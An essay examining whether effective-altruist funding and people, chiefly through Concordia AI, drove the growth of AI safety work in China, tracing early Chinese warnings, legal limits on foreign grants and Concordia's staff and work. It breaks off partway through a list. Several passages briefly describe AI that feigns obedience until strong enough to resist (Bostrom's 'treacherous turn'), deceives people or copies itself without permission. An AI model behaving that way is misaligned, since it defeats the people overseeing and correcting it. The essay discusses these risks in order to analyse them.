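# Effective-altruist-linked organizations in China and the growth of Chinese AI safety work

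## What the effective-altruist explanation claims and how China can test it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good. Many of them prioritize risks from advanced artificial intelligence, and a foundation close to the movement is the largest philanthropic funder of work on those risks. Since about 2017, people and organizations with ties to EA have tried to interest Chinese researchers in these risks. They have worked mainly through Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

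These efforts also bear on an argument that Western AI companies do more than Chinese ones to prevent catastrophes because effective altruists built and funded the research field the Western companies drew on. If that is right, AI safety work in China should vary depending on where the movement reached.

### How the movement came to pay for AI safety

A group of Oxford academics coined the name "effective altruism" in 2011. *What is effective altruism?*, the movement's introduction, describes a research field and a community that acts on the results, and it tells readers to look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. The standard example is malaria nets, which the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated can save a child's life for about $5,500. Similar reasoning led some members to focus on AI. The stakes are enormous if machines more capable than people might slip out of human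 control, and by the introduction's count only a couple of hundred researchers worked on this problem, while tens of thousands worked on making AI more powerful.

Concern about extreme risks from AI predates effective altruism (EA). Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and it turned to the dangers in 2005. Some of the early money came from technology investors with no particular attachment to EA. Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute. Large-scale EA funding began only after Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife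 Cari Tuna, opened a program on AI risk in 2016. By 2023, Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to the field.

Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and sharply increased its spending. Its report *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Other funders are much smaller. For 2025, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant-seekers, lists about $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $35 million from a fund that distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money. Some funders on the list have little to do with EA, such as Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. These totals may soon look small.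 Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of its November share offering, though nobody yet knows how much of that will go to AI safety.

Most of this giving pays for field-building, which means creating a research community as well as funding its research. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the movement, lists examples in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, including career advice, workshops, student groups, shared offices and grants. People moved along with the money. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, whom Campos and Schiff treat as central to the field's EA-linked turn, each led the safety team at OpenAI for a time. Amodei then left to start Anthropic, and Christiano to start a research nonprofit.

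### The claim about Western and Chinese labs

The podcaster Nathan Labenz came close to stating the EA explanation after two weeks in China in July 2026, though he credited philanthropists in general rather than effective altruists in particular. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he argued that AI safety began as a fringe subject and survived because a few philanthropists took it seriously enough to fund it. He argued that nothing similar could grow in China because nonprofits there need more government approval and mostly stick to uncontroversial social services.

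According to the effective-altruist explanation, donors funded a community of safety researchers when neither universities nor companies would. That community worked out the concepts and trained the staff who then joined OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and made safety work a normal part of building a frontier model. The movement claims some of this credit in its introduction, which says that people inspired by EA helped start teams at DeepMind and OpenAI to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values. On this account, the later steps could not have happened without such donors, whom China supposedly lacks.

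How big is the gap that needs explaining? Labenz concedes that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, but he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference, and that the other American companies look a good deal more like the Chinese. At first sight this suits the EA explanation nicely, since Amodei and Christiano shaped safety work at OpenAI and Amodei went on to run Anthropic. It is weaker support than it looks. The same two companies also build the most capable models, so they run into new dangers before anyone else does. DeepMind is awkward for the theory as well. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel, who became their first investor, so its links to the AI-risk community go back to the company's beginnings. Yet Labenz places Google's Gemini among the models that are easier to jailbreak, that is, to talk out of their safeguards. (Resistance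 to jailbreaks is only one measure of safety work, of course.)

Other explanations don't involve philanthropy. A Chinese startup a year behind the leaders may assume that any disaster at its level of capability would have happened already. A company may regard safety standards as the government's responsibility, or it may lack the computing power for thorough testing. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report hearing this last complaint from several people at this summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

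Western history alone can't settle the matter, because it happened only once. Campos and Schiff describe a long-running dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave safety-minded people a say in the company. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe. The same problem applies to the whole field, since the companies might have hired safety researchers anyway once their models became alarming enough. A second country that builds the same technology with a much smaller EA presence is about the closest anyone can get to observing the alternative.

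### Frontier safety, content safety and a Chinese word

Any such comparison depends on what counts as safety work. Frontier safety addresses severe risks from the most capable models, namely loss of human control or help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to grow a pathogen is one example. Content safety keeps a model's output within legal and political limits, as when a chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen, and it was the main aim of China's early rules on generative AI. The two are easy to confuse from outside because the engineering can be much the same.

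The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so an official document about AI *anquan* may concern censorship, hacking, AI escaping human control, or all three. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, keeps both English words when he translates the title of a 2025 report from a government research academy as "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report". The report covers jailbreaks, software vulnerabilities, models that make things up, floods of low-quality AI posts on a news platform and, among the "unknown risks", lapses in value alignment. A count of *anquan* publications would include the whole report, though only a small part of it concerns frontier safety. Regulators give frontier safety even less weight, since contacts close to them told Graylin that the working definition of safety was security and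 information control.

The English term "AI safety" is not much clearer. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that safety researchers and organizations don't talk as if a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. That simple definition would include a project to stop chatbots from inventing legal citations, which many people in the field would hesitate to call AI safety.

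The narrow meaning of safety is the right one for the EA explanation, because frontier safety is what EA donors set out to fund and what Western labs supposedly do more of. The Chinese government requires content safety regardless of EA, so counting it as safety work would trivially refute the claim that China needed EA.

### Ties of money, people and partnership

"EA-linked" needs a definition just as much, because a link can mean anything from a founder's life history to a shared conference panel.

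An organization has a money tie if it takes funds from an EA donor. One example is FAR.AI, the American research nonprofit where the organizer of IDAIS began as a project. Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million for FAR.AI over three years, according to a grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki (2026).

An organization has a people tie to effective altruism if its founders or staff have taken part in the movement. Anthropic has one through Amodei. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls him a key figure in EA's early days but notes that he now denies any link. Pollard reports that Amodei's co-founder Jared Kaplan remembers a car ride when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good, almost exactly the question at the center of EA.

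A partner tie is looser and covers those who work alongside an EA-linked organization without taking its money or sharing its staff. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, an Open Philanthropy grantee, released a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the signatories included senior figures from China's AI community. Signing such a statement is a weak tie, while running events together for years would be a strong one. These differences matter because a grant can pay for research that would otherwise not happen, whereas a joint statement may only show that two groups already agreed.

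None of these ties shows what anybody believes. EA has no membership or central authority, as the movement's *Frequent questions & honest objections* explains, and some people take inspiration from its ideas without identifying with it. Grantees often just need money. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute for AI safety. The grant creates a financial tie but isn't evidence of his ethical views.

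It is also hard to know what to make of people who deny being effective altruists. The essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Some of them have surely changed their minds, but the label has also become a liability. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". The label could do more harm in China, since Labenz heard that some people there regard AI safety itself as a Western scheme to slow the country down. The causal question doesn't require knowing what researchers believe, because a grant pays a researcher's salary whatever she thinks of the donor's philosophy.

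### What the explanation predicts for China

The EA explanation can mean that contact with the movement is enough to produce frontier safety work, that such work requires the contact, or both. If contact is enough, safety work should grow at the Chinese institutions that EA-linked organizations reached, so contact without growth is evidence against this claim. If contact is necessary, little safety work should grow elsewhere, so growth at institutions with no documented contact is evidence against it. Hardly anyone would defend either claim without exceptions, so it is more sensible to read the explanation as saying that safety work tends to grow after contact, and to grow more where there was more contact.

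People were making both objections before there was much to measure. In 2023 a writer in China complained, in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, that Chinese effective altruists had been building a field for more than five years and "I see no field", which is an argument that EA work had not been sufficient. In the comments, the writer also argued that it was not necessary, because Chinese people could come to care about AI safety without EA, and that importing the movement's whole outlook would do harm. Other commenters disagreed. One said the post offered almost no evidence, and another had given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety that drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat. Both sides relied on impressions rather than a dated record of who met whom and what they published or changed afterwards.

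Even reliable dates leave two problems. Organizers tend to invite people who are already interested, so growth after contact may reflect that interest more than the effect of the meeting. And an institution that no EA-linked group ever contacted may still have absorbed the ideas. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that when Amodei published an essay on AI risk in January 2026, a popular WeChat account summarized it the next day. Growth at an uncontacted institution would show that direct contact was unnecessary, but not that Chinese researchers would have taken up the subject without a Western field to read about. The Chinese case can't test that, because the Western field existed the whole time.

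The outcomes to check are research papers, company practice and government policy. Papers are the easiest to date and list their authors' affiliations, but a paper can appear without changing any product. Company practice bears most directly on the EA explanation. It includes whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, publishes the results and commits in writing to what it will do if a model fails. Government policy includes laws, technical standards and official bodies such as the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Policy is the hardest to trace to EA because a government has its own reasons for wanting to restrict AI, including political control.

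## Early contacts, 2017 to 2022, and the concern that already existed in China

Chinese readers were arguing about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, about two years before effective altruists took much interest in China. In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban posted a long essay on the subject. A Chinese translation followed in February and spread widely on WeChat with the headline that AI had reached "the singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. William Wang (2015), then an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calm readers in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), an article in a Chinese computing magazine. He wrote that Urban had mixed speculation with hand-drawn charts not based on data, and that many readers were now asking whether humanity could only wait to die.

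Any later growth in Chinese safety work started from some existing concern. The comparison depends on how much concern there was and whether it had led anyone to do research.

### Warnings from Chinese scientists and officials

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. At least one scientist, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was thinking about it earlier. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, describes a 2015 article in which Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human one. He was mostly hopeful, and thought such a machine might be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that "whether we'll encounter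 angels or devils remains to be seen".

Other warnings came from outside computer science. The physicist Stephen Hawking (2017) told a Beijing technology conference by video that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity", and then took questions from Chinese scientists, investors and internet users. A year later Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, translated a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a well-known philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhao treated superintelligence as an existential risk to humanity. He wanted a new world political order, enough energy that people and machines need not compete for it, and a kind of bomb inside each AI that would go off if the system tried to rewrite its own program. Ding was working at Bostrom's institute in Oxford at the time, so in this case an EA-linked organization was learning about concern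 that already existed in China.

In 2019, milder versions of these worries appeared in official and semi-official documents. In May, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute that Huang later headed, led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The principles encourage continuous research on the risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and Tsinghua and Peking universities endorsed the text the day it came out. A national expert group issued its own principles the same year. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* translates their aim as AI that is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", using a slash because *anquan* can mean either "safe"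 or "secure". China's Ethical Norms of 2021 went further and called for AI to remain under human control.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who chaired the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua, led work on another set of AI principles in 2019. That July, CISS ran a session on AI risks and governance at the World Peace Forum in Beijing and released a study of how young Chinese people saw those risks. In November, Fu shared a panel with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt. According to her own notes, *Remarks on Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*, she said that superintelligence was still a long way off, that AI had already overtaken people in some narrow areas, and that China favored common international rules.

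Principles that encourage research on superintelligence don't fund it, and "controllable" AI may mean AI that the authorities can control. Some Chinese scholars noticed that the research was missing. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), argued that ethical constraints and corporate self-regulation could not contain the dangers of AI, including the future danger of "strong AI", and that academics should build a specialized field to study them. Wang was a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had a grant from his own institute.

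*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey conducted from May to July 2021, before ChatGPT made the subject popular. The survey received 1,032 valid responses, about 29% of them from people who researched or developed AI. It defined strong AI as AI at or above the human level. About 68% of respondents said that strong AI would pose an existential risk, but 77% said that people should develop it. Among the 63 respondents who held honors from BAAI or the main Chinese computing and automation societies, the figures were slightly higher, at 72% and 79%. Asked to describe the risks in their own words, respondents mentioned loss of control most often.

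These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Zeng and Sun's team spread the questionnaire partly through their own WeChat contacts, who were probably more interested in the subject than most people. The team also asked whether strong AI poses an existential risk without specifying how likely the disaster is, so someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably answer yes. Still, the results suggest that at least some Chinese researchers had thought about the problem.

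Huang's 2015 article, Zhao's essay and Fu's principles show no sign of contact with effective altruists. Their vocabulary may still have come from the Western debate, where AGI and superintelligence were already standard terms.

Some Chinese concern had different roots. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, worried about neural networks because they were fragile and hard to explain. At a conference in 2022 he said people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines approached human intelligence, but had lost control while the machines were still rudimentary. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress the problem. He dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, so his worries only partly overlapped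 with frontier safety.

### A plan for China that advised against outreach

In 2017 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, began studying how effective altruism should approach China. He went to a retreat on the question in Hong Kong and oversaw funding for someone to work on it full-time. In February 2018 he and Brian Tse published *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, which urged members of the movement to become China specialists. Tse later founded Concordia AI.

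The guide was mostly about helping the West understand China. Its revised version, 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, gives a rough target of at least ten effective altruists with good knowledge of the country within a few years. About four would work on AI, and the others on biological risks, foreign relations and other areas. Reaching that target would require 30 or more people to try the career. The existing community was small, with a WeChat group of around 100 Chinese-speaking members and local meetups in four cities. Tse, by then a policy affiliate at Bostrom's institute, made a similar case for cooperation in a talk on the movement's website, citing the eradication of smallpox and the protection of the ozone layer as precedents.

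Todd and Tse did not want to recruit effective altruists in China. They thought trying to build a broad movement there would probably do harm, because first impressions are hard to change. 80,000 Hours had learned this at home, where many people still believed its main advice was to take a well-paid job and donate the money. A mistake in China could do much more damage, since the one-party state distrusts grassroots organizing and a blacklisting would be almost impossible to reverse.

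The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义 (*youxiao lita zhuyi*), caused problems. The word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, the whole phrase sounded foreign, and the ending *zhuyi*, or "-ism", made it sound like a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. The guide suggested writing a Chinese version of these ideas from scratch, perhaps quoting Mozi instead of Peter Singer. Mozi was a philosopher who wrote about "universal concern" for all people around 400 BC.

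Todd extended the argument to other languages a month later in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). He recommended starting with conversations among friends and experts, writing materials only once a community had about 100 people, and publishing them only after a lot of testing. One commenter replied that most of this was an argument against mass publicity, and doubted that a small group could grow to 100 people with nothing to read in its own language. A commenter with experience in Germany and Switzerland agreed with Todd, saying that journalists there kept treating effective altruism as charitable giving or as the practical arm of Singer's philosophy, and brought up his views on infanticide.

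For much of this period, the movement's best-known guide to China advised people to hold back. Critics later blamed the movement for the lack of results, but there had been so little outreach that the lack of a field by 2022 is weak evidence that outreach fails. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* guesses that as of 2021 only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance.

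### Books, a newsletter and a lecture series

Meanwhile, Western books on AI risk were appearing in Chinese. In August 2022, the user jskatt posted *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The replies list Chinese versions of *Human Compatible* by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark and *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism. There was also a Chinese edition of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of technical research.

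Kwan Yee Ng, a research analyst at Concordia, replied to jskatt that Huang Tiejun and BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, had endorsed the Chinese translation of Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2021. Zhang also discussed the book and the safety of AGI with Russell at a leading Chinese AI conference. With those endorsements, the book could reach Chinese computer scientists who had never heard of effective altruism and might not have liked it.

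At the time of the exchange, Concordia had just finished what Ng called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Tegmark, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, the academics David Krueger and Jacob Steinhardt, and Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on alignment. All of them worked in the West. Concordia also translated alignment papers and articles to publicize the lectures.

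The series was a direct attempt at field-building, but it differed from what Todd had warned against because it covered a technical problem and left out the movement's moral philosophy. Jskatt argued for the same choice in the thread, saying that readers could skip most of the steps between an interest in doing good and a job in AI safety, since "one only needs to grasp why AI might be extremely dangerous". Jskatt also thought that translating alignment research was less risky than translating effective altruism. The early caution was fading in other ways too. That same month, Open Philanthropy was looking for bilingual people to help translate material on AI safety and effective altruism from English.

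The effect of the lectures is much harder to judge, because Ng named the speakers but gave no attendance figures and did not say what the audience did next. According to Ng, many Chinese safety researchers in early 2022 were working on robustness, which means making systems behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions, or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Few were working on how to give an AI the right goals, which Ng considered closer to the alignment problem.

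### State advisers who had read Bostrom

The strongest sign of Western influence in these years is an article on the security risks of AGI that Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and five colleagues published in 2021. Huang and Gao sat on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy. The article lists three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines that develop "consciousness" and escape control.

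Much of the rest comes from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book. The article takes up his "treacherous turn", the possibility that an AI obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist. It also goes through his four ways of giving an AI safe motives:

- write down explicit rules or goals
- limit the AI's ambitions
- start with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent
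- specify a procedure by which the AI can work out the right values for itself

Huang, Gao and their colleagues saw problems with these methods. An AI with the goal of making people smile, for instance, might do it by stimulating their facial muscles. They concluded that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. This is a fairly accurate summary of Bostrom, which is surprising in an article by two government advisers.

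It is much weaker as research. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the article "rather meandering" and finds it confused in places. For example, its authors propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then say in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult without simulating an entire brain. They use "consciousness" in one place to mean something like the ability to learn efficiently and in another to mean a dangerous tendency to evade control. They report no experiments. They also admit that China lagged behind the international frontier in this research and that Chinese universities and companies cared more about developing AI than about making AGI safe.

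There is no evidence that Concordia or anyone else in the effective altruism movement prompted the article. Tse and several colleagues helped with an English translation afterwards, which mainly made it known to foreigners. Tse did have some connection with Huang's academy, as a founding member of a BAAI network on AI and sustainable development. But the simplest explanation is that Huang, who had been writing about machine superintelligence since 2015, read the best-known book on the subject.

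If so, ideas about AI risk could reach Chinese state advisers through books, without help from any organization. This weakens the claim that Chinese scientists needed direct contact to take the risk seriously, but it does much less to weaken the claim that such contact was necessary for research. Scientists can learn about the treacherous turn from a book, but doctoral students also need supervision and years of funding, and the movement's money provided a good deal of that support in the West. *Superintelligence* was also not independent of the Western field, which Bostrom's institute had helped to start.

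### The sceptics of 2023

The bleakest assessment of this period was *AI Safety in China*, the second post by the writer who had complained in 2023 of seeing "no field" in China. The post, on the rationality and AI risk forum LessWrong, estimated that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists. Fewer than ten worked on technical alignment, and almost all the others did field-building.

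These numbers are one person's best guess. The writer gave no list of names or employers, and by their own account had completed only a semester of graduate study and was hoping to enter the field. The count also depends heavily on who qualifies. Including Ng's researchers on robustness and interpretability would probably raise it well above 20, although many of them may not have been thinking about severe risks. The claim that hardly anyone was working on alignment itself is easier to believe, because it fits what Ng said in 2022 and what Huang and Gao had admitted a year earlier.

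The writer also called effective altruism "a toxic brand in China", and blamed the idea of altruism more than anything particular to the movement. One commenter suggested that many Chinese families remember being deceived by people who claimed to be morally superior. The writer added that some EA employers wanted safety researchers to promise never to work on making AI more capable, and that Chinese researchers found this repugnant. The writer proposed dropping the EA label, funding open-ended technical research and overpaying the researchers so that they would tell their friends.

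One commenter replied that the language barrier was almost the whole problem, and that once someone explained the arguments competently, Chinese audiences would respond much as Western ones had. The same person noticed a contradiction in the post, which said that Chinese leaders take ideas seriously and then predicted that they would ignore a serious argument from an American president. The writer answered that Chinese leaders listen mainly to Chinese experts, and that these experts weren't worried. Another commenter pointed out that prominent Chinese scientists had just signed the statement on extinction risk. On altruism, a Chinese participant in the earlier discussion had said that many young people in China care about equality and doing good, and that no single description fits a country of that size.

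Nobody in the exchange had survey data on what Chinese researchers thought of effective altruism, so the claim that its brand was toxic remains an impression. It is plausible, since Todd and Tse had worried about the name five years earlier. But if the name was the main obstacle, it should have been fairly easy to avoid, because a lecture on alignment doesn't have to mention effective altruism.

### Why the money stayed outside China

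The effective altruism movement's greatest asset in the West was money, which it could hardly use in China because of a law on overseas nonprofits. The law took effect in January 2017, just as effective altruists were becoming interested in the country. A foreign nonprofit that wants to operate in mainland China must either find an official Chinese sponsor and register an office with the police, or work through a Chinese partner that files for permission for a temporary activity. Chinese organizations and individuals may not accept money from an unregistered foreign nonprofit to carry out its activities. Ordinary exchanges between universities and scientific institutes fall under other rules, so hosting a visiting lecturer is much simpler than running a grant program.

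80,000 Hours mentions another restriction, the ban on foreign nonprofits raising funds in China. That ban would have ruled out persuading Chinese donors to support Western charities, but it hardly matters to a foundation that wants to send money into the country. The main obstacles for such a foundation are the requirements to find a sponsor and register with the police. A Chinese institution that acts as sponsor takes on some political risk, and has little reason to do so for a foreign group worried about a technology in which the government wants to lead the world.

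Even legal grants could have backfired. The State Council had announced in 2017 that China should become the world leader in AI. If an American foundation had then paid Chinese think tanks and university groups to warn about AI's dangers, officials might well have seen this as an attempt to slow the country down. Some effective altruists feared that the government would crack down on the whole subject, leaving Chinese safety researchers worse off than if they had received no money. The writer on LessWrong disagreed. When asked how Beijing would react to a well-funded alignment project, the writer thought it would most likely do nothing, because it didn't care enough about the subject to interfere.

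The movement's own priorities also kept spending low. The 2018 guide said that in China, effective altruists lacked understanding rather than funding. In one respect this looks like a missed opportunity, because researchers were cheap. The writer guessed that a competent Chinese graduate in machine learning would cost about $30,000 a year, so $3 million would have paid a hundred for a year. Star researchers would have cost far more, and somebody would have had to train and supervise the graduates, but such sums were small for Open Philanthropy.

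80,000 Hours notes that some EA money went to organizations working on China, but little of it seems to have reached technical researchers inside the country. The writer knew of only one group in China doing technical alignment research, and its founder was paying for everything himself because he couldn't work out how to apply to Western nonprofits. Someone from the group replied to the post that they were using mathematical logic to study what happens to an AI's goals when its picture of the world changes, and that the work was going slowly for lack of funding.

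## Concordia AI: people, money and methods

Concordia AI describes itself as a certified social enterprise, meaning a business with a social purpose, and as the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. It has offices in Beijing and Singapore. Companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore have paid it consulting fees, as it disclosed in its 2024 report on AI safety in China. By contrast, the only technical alignment group that one observer could find in China in 2023 relied on its founder's own money.

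Operating as a business suits conditions in China, because the law on overseas nonprofits that kept EA grants out of the country doesn't stop a Beijing business from selling advice to a Chinese company. The drawback is that the most likely buyers of AI safety advice are the companies whose models Concordia worries about.

### Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng

Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a short biography. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview with Labenz, he said he had started out in AI about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua University and a startup that made deep learning hardware. After DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the world's best Go players, Tse became more interested in the questions it raised about governing AI than in the technology. He became a policy affiliate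 of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, where he studied how governments had handled earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release GPT-2, an early language model that the company at first held back for fear of misuse. He then went back to Beijing and founded Concordia, also around 2019.

He also did some work with BAAI in Beijing, which by his account included developing one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He didn't name the document, but it was probably the Beijing AI Principles of 2019. If so, someone with close EA ties contributed to one of the earliest semi-official Chinese texts on AI ethics, and the principles are not clear evidence that Chinese concern about the subject arose independently of EA. The extent of his contribution is unclear, since Zeng Yi led the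 drafting.

Kwan Yee Ng, who described Concordia's first alignment lectures on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, now oversees its international work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she is a research affiliate, describes her earlier career in its profile *Kwan Yee Ng*. She studied international relations in London, took a master's degree at Peking University and was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. She then worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known scholars of US-China relations. She also helped write the first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which 75 experts oversaw with the support of 30 countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her among its contributors.

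Concordia therefore has a clear people tie to effective altruism. Tse co-wrote the movement's best-known guide to China, and both he and Ng held posts at EA-linked institutes in Oxford. The tie was strongest in the early years. Tse remains a policy affiliate of GovAI, now an independent nonprofit, but his GovAI profile, *Brian Tse*, lists mostly posts at Chinese and international bodies. Such an affiliation is closer to a partner tie, because it keeps two groups in touch without giving either much say over the other.

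When Labenz asked about his background, Tse did not mention effective altruism. He may have been tactful, or he may not see the movement as an important part of his story. People with ties to the movement usually have other ties too. Ng, for example, learned about existential risk from Oxford philosophers, but she also learned about China's foreign relations from a leading Chinese specialist.

### Who pays

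Concordia's financial ties are its least certain. In the 2024 report, it called itself an independent institution, neither affiliated with nor funded by any government or political group. It disclosed the consulting fees as a possible conflict of interest and said that no financial dealings with those companies were related to the report. The disclosure doesn't name the clients, give amounts, or state whether Concordia has philanthropic donors.

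EA funders publish many of their grants, so their records may show whether they have funded Concordia. Open Philanthropy kept a public table of its AI grants by recipient, amount and date, and a search for Concordia's name finds nothing. This is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy never funded Concordia, because a grant can pass through another organization or be listed under a project's name.

Other funders' public records have explicit gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the movement's pooled donation funds, paid out about $12.2 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million between them, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. A grantee in China would have had better reasons than most to ask for this, so a name's absence from the published reports is only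 weak evidence that the fund made no grant.

Personal connections are easier to find than grants. In 2024, twelve people recommended how to give away some of Jaan Tallinn's money. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Benjamin Todd, Tse's co-author on the China guide, among those who agreed to be named. Tse is therefore connected to a major EA donor through Todd, but this is not evidence that Tallinn gave him anything.

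The public record fits two accounts of Concordia's funding, which imply quite different roles for EA. In one, consulting fees covered Concordia's costs from the start, so the movement supplied some people and ideas while Chinese demand sustained the organization. In the other, EA donors paid for the core staff and the fees were a sideline, which would make Concordia a fairly ordinary case of EA field-building in China.

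### Explaining China to foreigners

Much of Concordia's visible work aims to help the West understand China, following the plan Todd and Tse set out in 2018. Its staff read Chinese policy documents, technical papers and speeches, and turn them into English reports, databases and translations. They have published an overview of AI safety in China every year since 2023, and the 2026 edition came with an interactive website. Their newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (unrelated to the LessWrong post of the same name), appears about every two weeks. By 2024 it had more than 700 subscribers from AI companies, governments, think tanks and the media.

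Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, for example, covers the Chinese response to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer and accounts). It describes government action, guidance from cybersecurity firms and technical work. The technical work includes a security framework from Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group, and a security audit tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute. Under the heading "Implications", Concordia AI argues that OpenClaw had turned the safety of agents into a national concern. Someone who doesn't read Chinese would need days to assemble this information and might never find the audit tool.

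Concordia's staff are often careful not to overstate their evidence. The 2024 report includes a poll by *The Paper*, a state-backed news outlet, in which 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. Concordia warned that over two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, that they could have understood "loss of control" in several ways, and that the pollsters had not asked how they would weigh AI's dangers against its benefits.

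Concordia reports on a field it belongs to and wants to see grow. It acknowledges this and says its position also gives it a better view of the field. Both points are fair, but a reader abroad can seldom tell whether a given claim reflects Concordia's interest in the field's growth or its inside knowledge.

A speech by Tse in May 2024 is a useful example. Concordia was one of ten academic and civil society organizations at the AI Seoul Summit, six months after Tse had attended the first such summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. In remarks published by Concordia AI, he asked ministers to do three things:

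- agree on red lines, meaning risks that no country should tolerate, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself without permission
- build an international network to test for early signs of these risks
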